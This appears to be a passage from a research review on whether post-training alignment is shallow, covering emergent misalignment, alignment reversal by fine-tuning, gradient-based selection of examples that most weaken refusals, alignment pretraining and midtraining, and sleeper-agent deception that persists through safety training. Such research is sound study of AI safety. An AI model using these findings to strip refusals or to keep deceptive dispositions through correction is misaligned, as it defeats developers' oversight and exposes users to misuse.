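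Fine-tuning may instead mainly undo earlier alignment training, so that the model behaves like its base model again. Consistent with this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But when Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions question by question, the scores correlated at only about 0.3. This correlation accounts for roughly 9% of the variation, so the misaligned models haven't simply reverted to their base models.

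There is equally good evidence against the idea that models store a single villainous character. Li and colleagues extracted a direction for misalignment from each of several fine-tuned models. The directions from the medical-advice and financial-advice models were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from the medical-advice and insecure-code models were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Models told to act evil also differed from fine-tuned ones in that they were not consistently worse on prompts near the training data.

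Selection therefore explains where a fine-tuned model's traits come from better than it explains the resulting character. Fine-tuning appears to combine traits that the model can already express, in proportions that depend on the data, and it can tie that combination to new conditions. In Saxena's experiment, the cue had no particular connection with bad advice until training created one. Even if the model already had every trait involved, that link was new, and a model can learn such a link without moving far through weight space.

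## How easily post-training is undone

A little further fine-tuning can weaken a post-trained model's refusals, even when the new data are harmless. Researchers often take this as a sign that post-training does not change a model deeply, but "deeply" has at least three meanings in this debate, and each needs a different test.

A disposition may be deep in any of three senses. It may survive further training, which researchers test by training the model on something else and measuring the behaviour again. It may hold across contexts, which they test with unfamiliar subjects, competing incentives or prompts that push the other way. Or it may involve much of the model's computation, and testing that requires intervening inside the network, for example by swapping internal states between a base model and its post-trained version. A model could refuse on every subject and in every language, yet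 stop refusing after a few steps of further training.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the shallow view comes from LIMA, a 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues. They proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) recounts two early results that support this view. Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a strong instruction-follower with only 1,000 examples. In 2024, Lin and colleagues used a carefully designed prompt to get a base model to follow instructions without changing any weights.

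The hypothesis is hard to test because "knowledge" and "format" are vague. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with the length of a program:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter. In these terms, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes the program short for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one.

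Without such help, the base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K word problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's score to 72.2%. But the base version of SmolLM3 reached its best score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. For post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because post-training had included the training data for these tests.

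These results support the hypothesis for abilities, but a short program is weak evidence that a disposition is shallow. One bit is enough to choose between refusing and complying, yet that choice may affect thousands of kinds of request. The shortest program also shows only the minimum a model needs, and ordinary post-training may change much more than that.

A change with a short description may still extend beyond the output. Another group proposed in 2025 that knowledge is superficial only if training the output layer alone can bring it out, and found that such training wasn't enough for reasoning. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried training only that layer, it gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. They reply that there is no reason to restrict "superficial" to the last layer.

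*Represented but misread* (2026) tests where post-training changes a model. Its experiments swapped internal states between base and post-trained models while the models judged a text. From the middle of the network onward, swapping the states that represented the text did not change the judgement, so post-training had largely preserved the model's representation of what it read. But post-training had changed weights in the early layers and altered how the model used that representation when processing the question, which made the judgements worse. The paper calls this partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

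Samyak Jain and colleagues had reached a related conclusion in 2023. They fine-tuned models on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning often leaves existing abilities in place and adds a thin layer over them. If so, a model may seem to have lost an ability it still has, and a little more training could bring it back. Neither study settles whether refusing harmful requests works the same way, because judging a text and performing an artificial task both differ from having a disposition to refuse.

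### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) tries to explain why alignment should be easy to reverse. It uses the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token the model gave probability p, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and one with probability one eighth takes three. A model with a lower loss therefore compresses text into fewer bits.

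Ji and colleagues then treat the model as a compressor of limited capacity that has to handle three datasets at once: the pretraining data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and some further data D₃. The combined probability of each response is an average weighted by the size of the datasets:

p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

"Language Models Resist Alignment" analyzes a model trained on pretraining data, then alignment data, then a third dataset. Its theorem states that as the third dataset grows, the compression rate changes about k times as fast for the alignment data as for the pretraining data, where k = |D₁|/|D₂|. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion tokens of alignment data, k would be 1,000. The paper compares the datasets to springs connected end to end, with a dataset's size as its stiffness. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a weak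 one.

The theorem relies on the strong assumption that the probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters. In a Pareto distribution, a few responses have much higher probability than the rest. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

The theorem also doesn't account for the order of training. It treats the model as learning from all three datasets together, but in practice developers fine-tune on the new data alone, after the alignment data.

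The sign of the result is also doubtful. Ji and colleagues define their normalised compression rate as a constant minus the code length, so the increase they derive should mean that the data compress better, but they interpret it as a loss of performance. The theorem may still be useful as an argument about relative sizes, but the evidence that models move back towards pretraining has to come from the experiments.

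### Training forwards and backwards

In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the responses of later ones, and later checkpoints to imitate those of earlier ones. This backward training gave a lower loss than forward training in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096.

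The consistency is impressive, but the two losses come from different texts. The lowest possible loss on a set of responses depends on how predictable the responses are. If that minimum were 0.16 for the earlier checkpoint's responses and 0.20 for the later one's, the losses would differ by 0.04 even if both sets were imitated perfectly. The later checkpoint had also trained for longer, which may have made it better at fitting this kind of text. All three checkpoints had already been through some fine-tuning, so none of the comparisons measured a return to the base model.

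The second experiment looked for what the paper calls rebound. Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed as the negative training continued. A similar pattern appeared with safe and unsafe conversations.

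Ji and colleagues argue that the models' scores fall quickly while the models are far from the pretrained distribution, and more slowly as they approach it. A simpler explanation may be that ten thousand positive reviews teach a model how to write a film review as well as what tone to take. When trained on negative reviews, that model would only have to learn the new tone, while a model trained on fewer positive reviews would have to learn both.

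They also ran the experiment in reverse, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, and found the same elasticity, so the effect isn't specific to positive text. But the reversed result makes a pull towards pretraining harder to identify. If the base model wrote favourable reviews half the time, a run in either direction would pass through the base model's behaviour and continue beyond it. The tone of the reviews also can't show whether the model returned to the base distribution in any other respect.

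Larger models rebounded more. Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the bigger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining behaved the same way. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to fine-tuning. However, larger models may learn faster from any examples, in which case they would reverse faster even without a particular tendency to return to their pretrained behavior.

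Incidental features of the data also affect the results of experiments that train a model one way and then the other. Rao and colleagues found that most of an apparent realignment disappeared when they matched answer lengths.

### Which examples pull a model back

Ji and colleagues treat the later data as a whole. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, extend the idea to individual examples. They suspected that the examples producing the largest gradients would do the most to reverse alignment, because the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training targets on those examples.

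Researchers fine-tuned two aligned models on three subsets of a harmless instruction dataset, each with 3,000 examples. One subset had the examples with the largest gradients, one had examples with gradients close to the median, and one was chosen at random. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the base model and from the original aligned model.

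| Model | Gradients | Harmful requests that succeeded | KL, base | KL, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | largest | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | median | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | largest | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | median | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Before this training, the success rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. In both models, larger gradients go with weaker refusals and with outputs closer to the base model's. These results are better evidence of a pull towards pretraining than the film reviews are, because Bach and colleagues compared outputs directly with the base model's.

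Even after training on the largest gradients, though, the Llama model had moved only part of the way back toward its base and was still much closer to the aligned model. It had become easier to misuse, but most of its post-trained behaviour remained.

The reason for the pull is also uncertain. Bach and colleagues describe the examples with large gradients as mostly short-answer tasks, whose short target answers clash with the aligned model's wordy style. Training on them may first remove the chat style, and refusals may weaken because they depend on it. The gradients of these examples pointed only slightly more towards the base weights than those of median examples, and only in the final layer. Bach and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

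They suggest leaving the examples with the largest gradients out of later fine-tuning. Keeping only those with the smallest gradients protected safety even better, but lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. How fast a disposition erodes therefore depends on the later data as well as on the disposition. It also depends on the training method, since Shenfeld and colleagues found less forgetting when models learned from their own samples.

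### Dispositions set during pretraining

If the volume of pretraining makes its effects hard to remove, developers could try to instill good dispositions during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in its text about AI. They tested the models on questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action.

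The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When invented documents about AI systems that behaved well made up about 1% of the text, the rate fell to 9%. Invented documents about AI systems that behaved badly raised it from 45% to 51%. The invented documents covered the same scenarios as the questions, but the documents about good behavior also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions that had no matching documents.

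Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same SFT and DPO. This narrowed the gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on the good examples, but didn't close it. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model.

Not every disposition lasted through post-training. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

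Timing and volume also mattered less than the compression argument implies. Models trained on the good documents only in the last 1% of base training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models trained on them throughout. The models that got the documents late saw about a tenth as much synthetic text.

Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, did, using a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained copies of the model on about 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents during midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. They then applied SFT and RLVR for reasoning, but no safety training.

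The copies still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but by less. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, the difference mostly disappeared, and on some tests the copy trained on the bad documents behaved better. So the disposition partly survived further training but didn't hold across contexts, though it would have looked deep on the original questions alone.

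### When 164 examples outweigh 190 million tokens

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier disposition against later data that conflicted with it. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of midtraining documents described clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew.

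They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of these documents and gave it some general instruction training. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the price always favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Similarly, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) had found that identical alignment training produced different values depending on the documents a model had been trained on beforehand.

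Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with cases where the cheapest crew was chosen, contrary to the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The comparison of sizes exaggerates the fragility here. The other 8,028 assignments were compatible with either motive, and all the fine-tuning evidence that distinguished the motives favoured price. That evidence was also in the same question-and-answer format as the test. The midtraining documents included many examples of clerks following the charter, but they read like ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant. The result still counts against the idea that the larger dataset prevails because it is larger.

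In ordinary conversation, the two versions of the model gave almost indistinguishable answers. Their answers showed knowledge of the charter, endorsed it and expressed a preference for following rules over making profits, at about the same rates. The 164 examples had changed the model's behavior but not its descriptions of itself. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a reasoning model sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing the cheaper crew anyway.

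The model's tendency to follow the charter generalized only partly, even when the fine-tuning data never contradicted the charter. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the model on assignments that always followed the charter but never demonstrated two of its seven clauses. The model followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Most of the results come from a single run per setting, in a simple invented task, and Baines and colleagues expect frontier developers to have better methods.

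### Dispositions that resist later training

Some trained-in behaviour is much harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that deceptive behaviour they had trained into language models persisted through safety training. The models learned this behaviour after pretraining, so the result is still the standard reply to the claim that fine-tuning is always shallow.

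More recently, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction into OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than one trained with the same amount of computation. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour in other fields, a benign counterpart to emergent misalignment.

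Prompts to adopt a harmful character had less effect on the model than on the comparison model, while prompts for helpful health answers worked equally well on both. This is good evidence that the disposition holds across contexts, because both models had received the same amount of reinforcement learning.

The test of further training gives weaker evidence. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model with the beneficial traits declined somewhat less than the comparison model on health questions and much less on everything else. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the result contrasts with that of Tice and colleagues, whose good pretraining documents gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

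### What reversal can show about a basin

Even if post-training is easy to undo, the model may have left its pretrained basin, because its behaviour can return to what it was without its weights doing so. Take the earlier two-weight landscape, 16(x + y)²(1 − x − y)², as the pretraining loss. A ridge separates the base model at (0, 0) from the post-trained model at (1, 0). Suppose the tendency to refuse is x − y, which is 0 for the base model and 1 for the post-trained one.

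Further training could now move the model to (0.5, 0.5) without raising the loss. Its tendency to refuse would return to 0, as in the base model, but the ridge would still separate the two models. A behavioural test would therefore show complete reversal, even though measuring loss along the line between the models would show that the trained model had not returned to the pretrained basin.

How quickly a disposition vanishes is also a poor guide to whether post-training moved the model out of its pretrained basin. Chen and colleagues found that very small steps in the worst directions destroy a model's abilities, so a disposition may vanish quickly because the model is sensitive in that direction.

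Bach and colleagues use "basin" to mean the region in which attacks on the model fail, which by their definition excludes the base model. A fine-tuned model can leave that region while its loss on pretraining text stays low throughout, so losing its refusals isn't evidence for or against its having left the pretrained basin.

A change that persists through later training doesn't show that the model has crossed into a new basin either. Suppose later training has a loss of ½λx² along some direction, where x is the model's displacement, so that each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, as in the sharpness example. With a learning rate η of 0.05 and λ at 1, less than 1% of the original displacement remains after 100 steps. With λ at 0.001, 99.5% remains. In both cases the loss is a single smooth bowl with no barrier. The displacement persists in the second case because later training hardly moves the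 weights along that direction.

A disposition that appears only under rare conditions could easily survive a long course of safety training and still disappear after a few examples that address it directly. If the safety training never produces those conditions, it puts little pressure on how the model behaves in them.

When a disposition comes from pretraining, its persistence is evidence against a move out of the pretrained basin. Tice and colleagues' model already favoured aligned actions as a base model and still did after SFT and DPO, as we would expect if post-training had left it close to where it started.
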